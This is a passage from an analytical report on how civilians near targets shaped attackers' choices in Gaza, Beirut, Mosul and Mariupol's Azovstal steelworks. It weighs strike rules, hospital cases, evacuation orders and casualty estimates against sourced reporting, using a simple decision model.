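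The strikes that followed are consistent with a high limit. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, from the London-based conflict monitor Airwars, notes that the Times drew on Airwars' records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These records count actual deaths, which can differ from what planners expected, but 136 such strikes are hard to explain as bad luck.

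From November 2023, amid international outrage, the army halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-priority targets, for example from 20 to 10. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the rules remained looser than before the war. Outside pressure may have contributed to this change, although the army was also trying to save bombs.

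Israel's two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior figure in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show how the change affected people near a target. In 2014 the army phoned his neighbours and gave a further warning with a "roof knock", usually a small munition dropped on the roof. Everyone left, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the army bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

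Israel lost its target in 2014 because it spared the neighbours, and by 2023 it was no longer willing to let a target go for that reason. In the decision rule, the relatives lost their protection because either the weight *w* on civilian harm had fallen or the value *V* of killing such men had risen. A senior officer told the Times that the army believed Israel faced an existential threat, which suggests a higher *V* but doesn't rule out a lower *w*.

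### Why bombing a tunnel brings down the houses above it

The IDF says it can set the heavy bombs it drops on Gaza's deep concrete tunnels to explode underground, which traps the blast and reduces its effect on the surface. But an underground explosion can also cave in the tunnel and undermine nearby foundations, so a building may collapse even though no bomb has hit it.

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2021) found that three buildings in Gaza City collapsed in May 2021 after missiles struck the road or pavement beside them, killing 44 civilians, 18 of them children. The Israeli army said that it had aimed at tunnels, and later said that the target was an underground command centre, but it gave no evidence that the centre existed. An air force source told +972 Magazine that professional staff had warned that buildings might fall, and that commanders went ahead anyway.

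On 31 October 2023 the army bombed Jabalia, a crowded refugee camp in northern Gaza, to kill the battalion commander Ibrahim Biari. Airwars counted at least 126 dead civilians, including 69 children. One army spokesman acknowledged knowing that civilians were in the area. Another, Jonathan Conricus, said that the main strike had landed between buildings. "We don't intend for the ground to collapse," he told reporters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). At a briefing the next day, the army said that the strike had caused tunnels to cave in, which brought down more buildings. The army had good reason to expect such collapses after 2021.

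A tunnel also hides the target's position within it. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army responded by bombing everything within a radius of tens and sometimes hundreds of metres. At least three such attacks killed scores of civilians and missed the commander. In the decision rule, not knowing where the target is lowers the chance of success *p*, which is a reason to hold back. The army instead raised *p* by bombing a larger area, which also increased *C*.

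The same sources said that Israel coordinated with US officials in real time about the expected casualties. If so, the US, which has more influence over Israel than any other foreign government, knew the figures and did not stop these strikes.

Hamas seems to have dug under homes on purpose. Ynet's *How Hamas' guerrilla tactics deepen Gaza's despair* cites a report, based partly on interviews with Hamas fighters, that the group hid tunnel shafts and ammunition in houses, mosques and medical facilities. But it did not count on the people overhead to prevent bombing. Guy Hazoot, an Israeli reserve general, told +972 that Hamas reacted to the 2021 bombing by buying 1,300 blast doors and adding ventilation shafts to disperse gas.

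### Evacuation orders and the people who stayed

An attacker can reduce the expected harm to civilians by getting them to leave. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli army told everyone in northern Gaza, about 1.1 million people by the United Nations' count, to move south. It dropped leaflets, broadcast warnings and telephoned the occupants of some buildings. Such orders save lives when people can obey them, but they also give the attacker one less reason not to bomb.

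The orders also affected casualty estimates. According to Ynet, planners often relied on a model that used mobile-phone activity across a wide area, whereas in earlier operations they had tracked who was in a particular building. In a hypothetical example, 40 people normally live in a block and phone data suggest that three-quarters of the neighbourhood has left, so the model estimates that ten people remain. If the families in that block stayed and took in relatives, 50 people may be inside, but the estimate is still below a limit of 20. The IDF says its estimates have been highly accurate but concedes that officers could not use the more careful methods in some phases of the war.

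Many people could not leave, including patients on ventilators, premature babies, and disabled or elderly people without transport. Some relatives and medical staff would not leave them. In October 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) called the evacuation of northern hospitals a death sentence for the sick and injured. Others doubted that the south was any safer, since Israel was bombing it too. Hamas urged residents to stay, and the IDF accuses it of using force to stop people from leaving.

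A general order to leave is also a poor substitute for a warning about a particular strike. When the IDF announced Biari's death, it repeated its call for residents to go south, but Airwars found no report that anyone in Jabalia had received a warning before the strike.

In September and October 2025, Israeli forces levelled at least 13 multi-storey buildings in Gaza City after forcing the residents out with almost no notice, according to Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2026). The buildings had housed thousands of people, many already displaced from elsewhere. Amnesty calls the destruction wanton and unlawful, while the army said Hamas was using the towers. The residents' presence delayed each attack only until they had left.

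### Al-Shifa Hospital

Many hospital patients cannot leave when an army orders an evacuation, and the laws of war protect hospitals more than housing. Al-Shifa, in Gaza City, was the largest hospital in Gaza. On 27 October 2023 the Israeli army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that Hamas was directing rocket attacks and commanding fighters from tunnels under five of the hospital's buildings, and that the tunnels could be entered from inside the wards. Israeli troops entered the hospital on 15 November.

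Four days after Hagari's briefing, the army dropped bunker-busting bombs in Jabalia. At al-Shifa, it surrounded the hospital above the alleged headquarters and sent in infantry instead. Something seems to have protected the site from bombing, and the hospital is the obvious explanation. However, a senior US official told The Washington Post, which published *The case of al-Shifa* (2023), that Hamas had held hostages in the compound until shortly before the raid. If Israel believed this too, it had another reason not to bomb. The hospital also can't account for all of the 19 days between the briefing and the raid, because the army first had to fight its way into the city.

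The siege killed patients without a bomb hitting their wards. Fuel ran out, ambulances could not collect the wounded, and staff said at least two premature babies died on 11 November after the incubators lost power. The United Nations counted at least 40 patients, including four premature babies, who died in the days before the raid and in its aftermath. Doctors dug a mass grave in the grounds for as many as 180 people. WHO staff who arrived on 18 November called the hospital a "death zone". HuffPost's *Evidence Doesn't Support Israeli Claims That Hospital Was Hamas Command Center* notes that the army had ordered the hundreds of patients and thousands of displaced people at the hospital to leave.

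Soldiers displayed about 12 rifles, some grenades and body armour. They uncovered a shaft in the grounds and, beneath the surgery building, a tunnel with two small bathrooms and two empty rooms off it. Security footage showed armed men leading two hostages through the hospital on 7 October, one of them on a trolley.

The Washington Post mapped the tunnel from the army's own videos. None of the five buildings that Hagari had named appeared to connect to it, and the newspaper found no evidence that it could be reached from the wards. The rooms showed no sign of recent use. GZERO Media's *The controversy around and under Al Shifa Hospital* mentions that Israel had built some of the underground rooms when it occupied Gaza in the 1980s, so the existence of a bunker proved less than it might have.

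Hamas called the Israeli claims "blatant lies". The US official said Washington was absolutely confident in its intelligence, but the government never published it. The public evidence supports the claims that there was a tunnel and that Hamas was in the hospital at some point, but it does not establish that a command centre was operating there in November.

Hagari said the rooms were empty because Hamas had known for more than a month that the army was coming, and had removed its equipment and sealed the tunnel. If he was right, the hospital protected Hamas long enough for the group to get its people and equipment out before it lost the site.

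The second raid began on 18 March 2024 without a public build-up. The army said fighters had returned to the hospital, and it surrounded the complex overnight before they could leave. Two weeks of fighting followed. The army said it had killed about 200 militants and detained hundreds more without harming patients or staff. Hamas denied its fighters were using the hospital, and Gaza's authorities said most of the dead were civilians.

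WHO reported that 21 patients had died during the siege. When its staff reached al-Shifa in early April, they found burnt-out buildings and bodies in shallow graves. Nobody outside the army has verified how many of the dead were fighters. If the Israeli figures are roughly right, surprise was more effective against fighters than nearly three weeks of public accusations had been. An attacker who draws that conclusion has less reason to give a hospital time to protect its patients.

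### The European Hospital

By May 2025 the army was willing to bomb hospital grounds from the air. On 13 May it dropped several heavy bombs on the courtyard and surroundings of the European Hospital, near Khan Younis, without warning the people inside. It said Hamas had a command centre underneath. The target was Mohammed Sinwar, who had become Hamas's most senior commander in Gaza after Israel killed his brother Yahya. Gaza's civil defence agency, which Hamas runs, reported 28 dead.

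The army had aimed beside the main buildings and did not flatten them, which may have saved many patients. But two days later WHO said that the hospital had stopped functioning, and that Gaza had lost neurosurgery, heart care and cancer treatment that no other hospital there could provide.

The evidence of what lay underneath is stronger than at al-Shifa. In June soldiers took foreign journalists to a tunnel beneath the grounds, near the emergency department, and the army said it had found Sinwar's body there and identified it. The army controlled the visit, so reporters could not inspect the whole network or confirm how Hamas had used it. But Hamas acknowledged at the end of August that Sinwar was dead. A very senior commander had almost certainly been in the tunnel, though it is less clear whether it was a working headquarters or a hiding place.

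The hospital patients didn't prevent the attack, though they may have changed where the bombs fell. Since the army gave no warning, the patients didn't visibly delay the attack either. The IDF's general position is that it need not warn when a militant might escape, but the law on hospitals is stricter and requires a warning. The more valuable a fugitive is, the more strongly an attacker will want to skip the warning.

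### Two bunkers in Beirut

In the autumn of 2024, Israel faced a similar choice twice within a month in Haret Hreik, a southern suburb of Beirut. It was at war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, which kept facilities beneath residential streets.

On 27 September Israeli aircraft bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters. The attack flattened several apartment blocks and killed Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader for 32 years, and other commanders. Lebanon's health ministry at first reported six dead and 91 wounded, and the toll rose as rescuers searched the rubble. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Israel had dropped dozens of bombs hoping that one would kill Nasrallah directly, but that he had probably suffocated.

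The residents got no warning. Later that night, the army did tell people to leave before it bombed what it described as missile stores under other buildings in the suburbs. Those warnings did not risk letting the targets escape.

On 21 October Hagari described a second bunker, under al-Sahel Hospital. He said that Hezbollah kept at least half a billion dollars in cash and gold there, and that Israel would not strike the hospital. He asked the Lebanese government and international organisations to stop Hezbollah from using the money, and added that the air force was watching the site.

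The hospital's director, Fadi Alameh, denied that any bunker existed and invited the Lebanese army to inspect the building. Journalists who toured the basement the next day saw no sign of one. Hagari had said the entrances were in neighbouring buildings, so a tour of the hospital could not rule out a bunker, but Israel never produced proof of one. Staff still moved the patients out because they feared an attack.

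The two cases differed in both target and site, so comparing them alone can't show which difference mattered. Two other attacks help to separate these factors. At the European Hospital, Israel attacked a commander under a hospital. On the night before Hagari's announcement, it had bombed branches of al-Qard al-Hassan, a finance association linked to Hezbollah, in ordinary buildings.

| Site | Senior commander | Money |
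|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings | Hezbollah headquarters: bombed without warning | Al-Qard al-Hassan branches: bombed after warnings |
| Hospital | European Hospital: grounds bombed without warning | Al-Sahel: not bombed |

On this evidence, a hospital could deter an attack on money but not one on a top commander. Ordinary buildings deterred neither, though the people in them got a chance to leave when the target was money. But there are only four cases, and one is from Gaza, where Israel had accepted civilian harm on a scale it may not have accepted in Beirut. Israel also held back at al-Sahel but not near every hospital. On the evening of Hagari's announcement, it struck across the road from Rafik Hariri University Hospital, elsewhere in Beirut, and killed at least 18 people. The Israeli army said it had hit a Hezbollah target and had not aimed at the hospital.

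Israel also had less to gain from bombing al-Sahel, and it had the better alternative of watching the building and waiting. Lawyers dispute whether money is a military objective just because it can pay for a war, and destroying a deep vault would probably have brought down the hospital above it. Waiting carried little risk because Hezbollah could hardly move that much cash and gold out unnoticed, whereas Nasrallah or Sinwar might have been somewhere else the next day.

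## Civilians kept inside Mosul, 2016 to 2017

The armed group Islamic State seized Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. It defended the city from houses, holes in walls and tunnels, so there was no single bunker that attackers could choose to bomb or spare, as Israel could in Beirut. In some districts its fighters broke through the walls between neighbouring homes, and in the Old City they linked the cellars underground, according to Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017). They had more than two years to prepare (Spencer and Geroux, 2021).

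Iraqi forces attacked Mosul on 16 October 2016, with air and artillery support from a US-led coalition. They announced the recapture of the east of the city on 24 January 2017, began the assault on the west on 19 February and declared victory on 10 July. The US Army's review, *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force* (Mosul Study Group, 2017), puts the defenders at 3,000 to 5,000 and the Iraqi force at 94,000.

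Because the defenders moved constantly, the attackers had to decide over and over how to deal with two or three men in a house that might also hold several families. They rarely had to make a single large decision about a command bunker.

### Why so many civilians remained

From October 2016, Islamic State rounded up people in villages around Mosul and took them into the west of the city. A man from one village told Amnesty International that fighters had moved about 100 families, roughly 1,500 people. "We were brought as human shields," he said. As the front line advanced, fighters again pushed residents back into the districts the group still held.

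Islamic State also killed people who tried to leave. The United Nations human rights office received credible reports that the group had killed 231 fleeing civilians between 26 May and 8 June 2017, at least 204 of them in three days. Residents said fighters welded front doors shut, planted explosives at the ends of streets and hanged captured escapees from electricity pylons.

The Iraqi government told residents to "stay and shelter", first in the east and then in the west. It later recommended escape corridors, but Islamic State mined the routes and shot at people using them. CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017), the record of a meeting between officials and aid workers, says it is unclear how much these instructions influenced residents. They probably mattered most early on, when leaving was less dangerous. Three months into the battle, about 200,000 people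 had fled, fewer than the planners expected. By the time the fighting reached the middle of west Mosul, families who tried to leave against the government's advice had to get past snipers.

West Mosul held 750,000 to 800,000 people when the assault on it began. As Islamic State lost ground, civilians crowded into the shrinking area it still held, and residents told Amnesty International that 15 to 100 people were sheltering in a single house. Not all of this crowding came from Islamic State deliberately using civilians as shields. Fighters evicted some families because they wanted their houses, and other families moved towards the front line hoping to cross it.

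### Restraint in the east

Concern for civilians visibly affected how the attackers fought in east Mosul. The Iraqi prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, ordered the Counter-Terrorism Service, the country's elite infantry, to advance without relying on close air support. Aircraft mostly hit targets chosen in advance, using guided weapons, and Iraqi and coalition gunners used less artillery than they later would in the west. Planners could take six to eight weeks to prepare and approve a deliberate strike. Coalition crews also watched for civilians. On 3 December, a British drone crew warned other forces about a large group of them, according to the UK government's *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria*.

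Islamic State learned to use these limits. The coalition would not attack a mosque unless fighters were firing on it from there, even if few people ever worshipped in the building. Fighters also sheltered under road overpasses, because they knew the attackers wanted to use the roads afterwards.

Iraq lost many of its best soldiers because of this restraint. Amnesty International's confidential sources put the Counter-Terrorism Service's dead and wounded in the east at 4,000 to 6,000, out of 8,000 troops. The estimate is rough, but even the lower figure is half the force. Many Islamic State fighters escaped across the Tigris and joined the defence of the west. The civilians therefore gave Islamic State some protection in the east by changing how the attackers fought, but they did not prevent it from losing that half of the city.

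Losses on this scale can push an attacker back towards bombing even if he cares about civilians as much as before. In the earlier worked example, an attacker with *w* at 1.2 values the air strike at 16, the ground raid at 19 and the siege or deal at 10, so he sends in troops. If he learns that his losses in the raid will be 40 instead of 25, the raid's value drops to 4 and the air strike becomes his best option.

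### Heavier fire in the west

In west Mosul, the Federal Police filled much of the gap left by the Counter-Terrorism Service. Amnesty International believes they had only two to six weeks of training before deployment. Iraqi units fired unguided Grad rockets and inaccurate improvised rockets with very large warheads. Attack helicopters also took part, and front-line troops could now call for coalition air strikes when they met resistance.

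The US had also made such strikes easier to approve. A December 2016 directive let some coalition troops call in aircraft without clearance from the "strike cell" in Baghdad, a headquarters team that checked individual targets. RallyPoint's *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq*, a reproduced Associated Press report, quotes an adviser attached to an Iraqi brigade as saying that requests used to go "through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". He said that after a second directive, advisers like him could provide air strikes and artillery fire directly.

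One resident told Amnesty International that an Islamic State fighter wished the group had also used human shields in the east, because they were working so well in the west. The Mosul Study Group also says that the defenders took full advantage of the coalition's sensitivity to civilian deaths. Yet the attackers used their heaviest weapons in the west. The shields may have slowed the infantry or spared particular houses, but they did not prevent the overall increase in bombardment.

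### The approval change or the denser terrain

Human rights groups suspected that the December directive was getting civilians killed. Human Rights Watch (2017) raised concerns about it within two weeks of the deadliest strike of the battle, and later argued that commanders were acting without the strike cell's information and advice. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, replied that the changes were "relatively minor adjustments" and had not caused the deaths (The Washington Times, 2017). The US military said its standards for a strike had not changed. If so, the directive changed who approved strikes but not the casualty threshold, unlike Israel's orders of October 2023.

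The timing gives the critics some support, since coalition aircraft released more weapons in January and February 2017 than in any earlier two months of the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). But the total was only about a quarter higher than in November and December, rising from just under 5,700 to a little over 7,000, and these figures cover Syria as well as Iraq.

Death rates differed far more between the two halves of the city than the number of bombs did. Lafta, Al-Nuaimi and Burnham (2018), in *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, surveyed 1,202 households and found death rates in the west nearly three times those in the east. A quarter more bombs could account for that only if each bomb also killed more people. The comparison is imperfect because the bombing figures stop nine days into the western assault and the survey also covers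 the years of Islamic State rule, although most of the deaths came during the offensive.

The directive also can't explain deaths from Islamic State snipers and booby traps or from Iraqi rockets. Households in the survey attributed 201 of 505 violent deaths to air strikes, 172 to explosions and 86 to gunshots.

Crowding and the loss of trained infantry explain the rise better. The infantry's losses gave commanders a reason to use more bombs and shells, and each one was likely to kill more people because the houses were crowded and close together. Some of that density came from the old street plan and some from Islamic State's forced movement of civilians. The approval change may still have made matters worse. The US removed a second check for some strikes shortly before the fighting moved into districts where any house might contain 100 people, which is where such a check is most useful.

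### The strike in al-Jadida

At about 8 a.m. on 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers on the roof of a house in al-Jadida, in west Mosul, fired at soldiers of the Counter-Terrorism Service. The local commander asked for an air strike. A US aircraft dropped one GBU-38, a 500-pound satellite-guided bomb, and the house collapsed.

According to the coalition, 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors died, along with four in the house next door and both snipers. Another 36 people with reported links to the house were missing. Airwars notes that rescuers reported at least 137 bodies. Local claims exceeded 500, but these may include people killed over several days of bombing in the neighbourhood.

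The Pentagon's investigator, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the bomb had set off a large store of explosives that Islamic State had placed in the house, and that this second explosion brought the building down. His team found residues of explosives that Islamic State used and that a GBU-38 does not contain, including nitroglycerin, according to WLRN (2017). WLRN also reports that the crater was at the rear of the building, away from where the bomb had entered and exploded on the second floor. Computer modelling indicated that one such bomb could not have done so much structural damage. An Iraqi inquiry agreed with Isler, according to the Pentagon's own news service (Garamone (2017), in *ISIS-Planted Explosives Caused Civilian Deaths in Mosul Strike*).

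Residents disputed this account even before Isler published it. TRT World's *House packed with families becomes death trap in Iraq's Mosul* (2017) carries an Associated Press investigation in which seven witnesses, including people who had been in the house, said Islamic State had not rigged it with explosives. Ali Zanoun, who survived five days under the rubble, said there had never been armed men inside. Another man told Human Rights Watch he had seen no sign of booby traps, though he had seen holes fighters had broken through the walls of this house and its neighbours. He left two days before the strike, so fighters could have brought explosives in later.

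The night before the strike, a fighter told the owners of the house and of the one next door that everyone should leave before morning and go deeper into Islamic State territory. This is consistent with a plan to blow up the house, but also with the group's usual practice of herding people back from the front. The residues and the crater, which point to explosives, are stronger evidence than the witnesses' failure to notice any. But both inquiries came from governments with an interest in blaming Islamic State, and Iraqi troops kept Human Rights Watch away from the site.

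In the investigation, Isler found that fighters had driven the civilians from their own homes, but that the building's owner, Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, had then invited them in. This corrected Townsend's statement, eleven days after the strike, that it looked as though Islamic State had forced them into the building. Abu Tawfiq was known for sheltering displaced families. When a neighbour warned him on the last evening that it was unsafe to have so many people inside, he answered that he couldn't turn people away.

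Amnesty International's *Iraq* (2017), a statement issued on the day the Pentagon published its findings, said the organisation could neither confirm nor deny them. By July, Amnesty International was arguing that the attack would have been disproportionate whether or not there were explosives, because a 500-pound bomb was too large to use against two snipers on a building full of civilians. The coalition said that it had chosen this bomb to limit the damage, and that the initial explosion was confined to the top floor. Proportionality is judged by expected harm, so Amnesty International's argument depends on showing that the planners should have expected people in the house.

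### Civilians the attacker does not see

The coalition said neither its forces nor the Iraqis knew civilians were inside, and an Iraqi security official told the Associated Press the same. In the decision rule, an attacker who knows of no civilians sets *C* at zero, so *wC* is zero however much he cares about civilian lives. The more than 100 people in al-Jadida therefore gave the snipers no protection, for the same reason that six hostages in Khan Younis did not protect the Hamas commanders near them.

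The attackers could have known more than they did. About 140 people had gathered in the house over six days, surveillance drones flew constantly overhead, and by mid-March everyone fighting in west Mosul knew that families were packing into shared homes. The coalition could have assumed that any house contained families unless it had evidence otherwise. The mere possibility that civilians were inside would then have protected the fighters, much as the possibility of hostages sometimes protected Hamas.

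Islamic State's methods helped to hide the civilians. It banned mobile phones, so trapped families could rarely tell anyone outside where they were. It also threatened to kill people who picked up coalition leaflets. Some leaflets carried instructions for parents to hang children's clothes on the roof to show that a family lived there. One resident told Amnesty International that US aircraft respected this signal, so fighters hid among families, but that Iraqi helicopters ignored it. Another resident hung up his children's clothes, but a rocket still hit his house. Such a signal protects fighters only if the attacker sees it, believes it and has orders to hold back.

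An attacker can also fail to recognize a protected place. On 29 December 2016, coalition aircraft hit a van carrying fighters who had just fired a recoilless rifle. The coalition established only afterwards that the van had been in a hospital car park, according to *Coalition strike results in possible civilian casualties* (2016), a release from its military command, CJTF-OIR.

Even when the attackers identified a real target, it could be gone by the time they fired. On 20 April 2017 a fighter walked through a house in the al-Thawra neighbourhood where 104 people were sheltering. The strike came an hour later, killing two of them and injuring almost everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2017) later examined seven attacks that had killed at least 44 civilians. Fighters were in or beside the homes just before or during three of the attacks, within 50 metres in two, and not nearby in the other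 two.

News of the al-Jadida deaths may have protected other people later. Truthdig's *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* reports that the coalition flew far fewer sorties over the city in April, after the public outcry. But Iraqi forces had halted their advance on 24 March, which the Mosul Study Group attributes to bad weather, stiff resistance and the terrain. With fewer troops on the move, they would have needed fewer air strikes even without the outcry.

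### Al-Jamhouri Hospital

Al-Jamhouri Hospital stands beside the Tigris in west Mosul. A man who worked there told Amnesty International that many foreign fighters had moved into the hospital with their families because they knew aircraft would not target it. By then it had stopped serving most civilians. One man with a mortar wound went home untreated after staff told him the hospital was only for Islamic State. Another man, shot in the leg by a sniper, got half a plaster cast and was left on the floor.

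The Mosul Study Group says defenders withdrew into the al-Jamhouri hospital complex, as they did into the tunnels and alleys of the Old City, to regroup and keep fighting. Iraqi ground forces had to fight for the complex. In the offensive that began in May 2017, separate branches of the Iraqi forces converged on this part of the city, and their poorly aligned advances sometimes led to flanking fire at the complex. Iraqi forces held all of west Mosul by 10 July.

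The hospital seems to have been a safer place for fighters to live and regroup than an ordinary house. The evidence that it deterred air strikes is thin, because it comes mainly from one employee's account of what the fighters believed. Any protection it gave them ended once infantry reached it.

### Estimates of civilian deaths

In October 2017, CIVIC and InterAction found no comprehensive public estimate that separated the deaths caused by Islamic State, Iraqi forces and the coalition. The available figures cover different periods, areas and attackers.

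| Source | Civilian deaths | Coverage | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 735 | Its own operations in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to September 2017 | Its own assessments |
| Amnesty International | At least 426 | 45 Iraqi or coalition attacks in west Mosul | Interviews, checked against imagery |
| Iraq Body Count | 1,254 | Air strikes on west Mosul, March and April 2017 | Media reports, checked with hospitals and officials |
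| Iraqi officials | 3,000 to 4,000 | Mosul | Not stated |
| Airwars | Up to 5,805 | Iraqi and coalition attacks in west Mosul, 19 February to 19 June 2017 | Monitoring of reported deaths |

CIVIC and InterAction attribute the last figure to Amnesty International and say that it includes people killed by Islamic State. Amnesty International attributes it to Airwars and says that it covers only attacks by Iraqi and coalition forces. If so, a total for the whole battle would also have to include everyone killed by Islamic State, in the east or during the last three weeks of fighting.

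For the household survey, four doctors from Mosul visited 40 neighbourhoods and interviewed 30 adjacent households in almost every one, asking who had died since June 2014 and how. The monthly death rate among men rose from 0.71 per 1,000 under Islamic State's rule to 13.36 during the offensive.

The 505 violent deaths equal about 6.7 percent of the 7,559 people in the sample. If the same share of the roughly 1.5 million people thought to be in Mosul when the battle began had died violently, there would have been around 100,000 deaths, many times more than any of the counts. The survey included only households that stayed throughout, while nearly 900,000 people fled, so it overrepresents people who were in danger longest. But it missed families with no survivors to interview. It is therefore more useful for comparing causes of death, and the two halves of the city, than for estimating total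 deaths.

### The US Army's lessons

The Mosul Study Group completed its review in 45 days and wrote mainly about how to fight in dense cities. It found that strikes on fleeting targets had become normal because the slower process for planned strikes could not keep up with troops on the ground. It argued that speeding up that process would help match weapons to targets and save munitions. It also wanted more air controllers near the front and a shared picture of the battlefield, because units were using different maps and imagery. InsideHook's *U.S. Army Report Critical of Mosul Battle With ISIS* (2017), relaying The Wall Street Journal, adds that the Army's study found problems in communicating with trapped residents. Better communication might have helped the families in al-Jadida more than a faster strike process.

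Modern War Institute's *What the Mosul Study Group Missed* argues that the Army's quick study of the battle isolated it from the wider campaign and misled readers about some of the battle's lessons. A passage from the article, quoted on the military networking site RallyPoint (RallyPoint's *What the Mosul Study Group Missed* (2019)), describes a "Precision Paradox", in which accurate strikes produced "a creeping wave of destruction across the city". A bomb can hit the right house after the fighter has left it, and the attacker then bombs the next house the fighter enters.

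Residents of the Tanak neighbourhood told Amnesty International that a truck with a machine gun drove around for about 20 days while Iraqi or coalition forces tried at least seven times to hit it. The forces missed it each time and killed many civilians. Human Rights Watch used satellite images taken that spring to count more than 380 impact sites in Tanak, most of them probably on homes and shops.

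## Civilians in the bunkers of Mariupol's Azovstal steelworks, 2022

On 20 April 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that about 1,000 civilians were sheltering in Azovstal, a steelworks in the Ukrainian port of Mariupol, according to Axios' *Putin orders Russian forces not to storm Mariupol holdout*. Russia therefore could not claim, as the coalition did after the strike on the house in al-Jadida, that it had not known families were inside. On 21 April Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cancelled a plan to storm the plant.

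By then Azovstal was the last part of Mariupol that Ukrainian forces held. The steelworks covers about 11 square kilometres beside the Sea of Azov, above Soviet-era bunkers and tunnels. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said there were more than 2,000 defenders. Most belonged to the 36th Marine Brigade and the Azov Regiment.

### How many civilians were inside

Fortune's *Putin claims Russia has taken control of Mariupol* (2022) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Iryna Vereshchuk agreed with Zelensky's figure of 1,000 civilians, while the mayor, Vadym Boychenko, estimated between 300 and 1,000. Shoigu told Putin only that there might be civilians in the plant. Meduza's *Putin changes tack in Mariupol* (2022) reports that most of the civilians were soldiers' relatives and that others were plant workers who went there because they knew about its shelters.

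Far fewer people than that came out. The United Nations counted 101 in the first evacuation, and the ICRC's *Ukraine*, a news release on a later convoy, reports another 51, for a total of 152. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian defence ministry* (2022) reports that Shoigu gave a total of 177 on 20 May, which equals the 126 people Russia claimed to have brought out in the first evacuation plus the same 51.

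Some civilians may have died or left by other routes, and these counts may miss men of fighting age, but 1,000 still looks several times too high for late April. A Ukrainian official claimed that about 500 had left the plant by 6 May, but that figure probably includes people from the rest of the Mariupol area, since the UN's first two convoys carried nearly 500 people from the plant and the surrounding area combined.

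### From the cancelled storming to the surrender

| Date in 2022 | Civilians in the plant | Russian action |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 300 to 1,000, by the mayor's later estimate | Heavy bombing and an ultimatum to surrender |
| 21 April | No known change | Putin cancels the storming and orders a blockade |
| 22 to 29 April | Food and water run short | Shelling continues, by Ukrainian accounts |
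| 30 April to 2 May | 101 leave, by the UN's count | Local ceasefires, with strikes on Mariupol between them |
| 3 to 5 May | About 200 remain, by the mayor's estimate | Ground assault with air and naval support |
| 6 to 7 May | The last women, children and elderly people leave | Assault continues, by Ukrainian accounts |
| 16 to 20 May | None, by Ukraine's account | The defenders surrender in stages |

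About ten hours before Putin's order, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, whose fighters were in Mariupol, announced that the plant would fall that day. Shoigu told Putin in a televised meeting that storming it would take three or four days, and Putin told him to seal the area so tightly that a fly could not get through.

The order halted the major ground attacks but not the shelling. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21*, by Clark, Barros and Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, records no major Russian assault in the first day, although local sources reported fighting around the plant. Ukraine's foreign ministry complained of constant bombardment. A plant worker who had been sheltering there since 6 March told DW in *Azovstal eyewitness recounts her ordeal* (2022) that she stopped going outside altogether from about 20 April.

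On 3 May, as the first evacuees reached Ukrainian-held territory, Russian troops attacked with tanks and infantry and tried to land more men from boats. Sviatoslav Palamar, the Azov Regiment's deputy commander, said that overnight shelling and air strikes had killed two civilian women and wounded ten other civilians. Russia said the defenders had used the ceasefire to take up firing positions, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian civilians evacuated after weeks of hiding in Azovstal steel plant* (2022).

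Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov denied on 4 May that an assault was happening. He said that Putin's order still stood and that Russian forces were only suppressing fighters who came out to shoot (TASS's *Russian forces grinding down militants’ fighting capacity at Azovstal, notes Kremlin*). Ukrainian sources reported the same day that Russian troops had broken into the plant, and on 5 May Ukrainian officers confirmed that their forces were losing ground inside. Peskov's denial is hard to reconcile with either report.

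### Why Putin called off the storming

Putin told Shoigu that he wanted to protect the lives and health of Russian soldiers, and that nobody needed to crawl through catacombs. This motive is plausible, although he said it on television, where any leader would want to appear careful with his troops. Fighting through tunnels causes heavy casualties, and ISW had long judged that the Russian battalions in Mariupol were badly depleted. The motive also fits the continued bombardment, which put few Russian soldiers at risk.

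It fits the events of 3 May less well, because Russia then sent soldiers into the steelworks, which Putin had said they need not enter. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 4* (Stepanenko, Hird and Clark) cites a US official who said that only about 2,000 Russian troops were left in the city, no more than Russia's own estimate of the number of defenders. Twelve more days of shelling and hunger may have lowered the losses *S* that the attacker expected from an assault. ISW also suggests that the Kremlin wanted to claim all of Mariupol by 9 May, when Russia celebrates the defeat of Nazi Germany, which may have raised the target's value *V* in the decision rule.

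The option of a siege, the alternative *B* in the rule, also helps to explain Putin's order to cancel the storming. Russian forces had surrounded the plant, and ISW expected them to starve the defenders out. The Kyiv Independent's *Mariupol defenders post new video of civilians trapped in Azovstal* describes a video in which a woman in the bunkers said on 24 April that there was enough water for another week. Putin also declared Mariupol captured on the day he cancelled the storming, which gave him some of the political benefit of a victory without the casualties.

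It is less clear why Russia then interrupted the siege on 3 May, even though it was working and could have continued. If ISW is right about the 9 May anniversary, Russia attacked because waiting had become politically damaging, but the plant had not fallen by that date.

Concern for civilians is the weakest of the three explanations. Putin did not give it as a reason, and a blockade that keeps out food starves children along with soldiers. Days earlier, Russia had used strategic bombers against the plant. On 26 April Putin told the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that civilians, "if any", were free to leave (TASS's *If there are civilians trapped in Azovstal*). He in effect disputed that *C*, the expected harm to protected people, was above zero, although his defence minister had raised the possibility.

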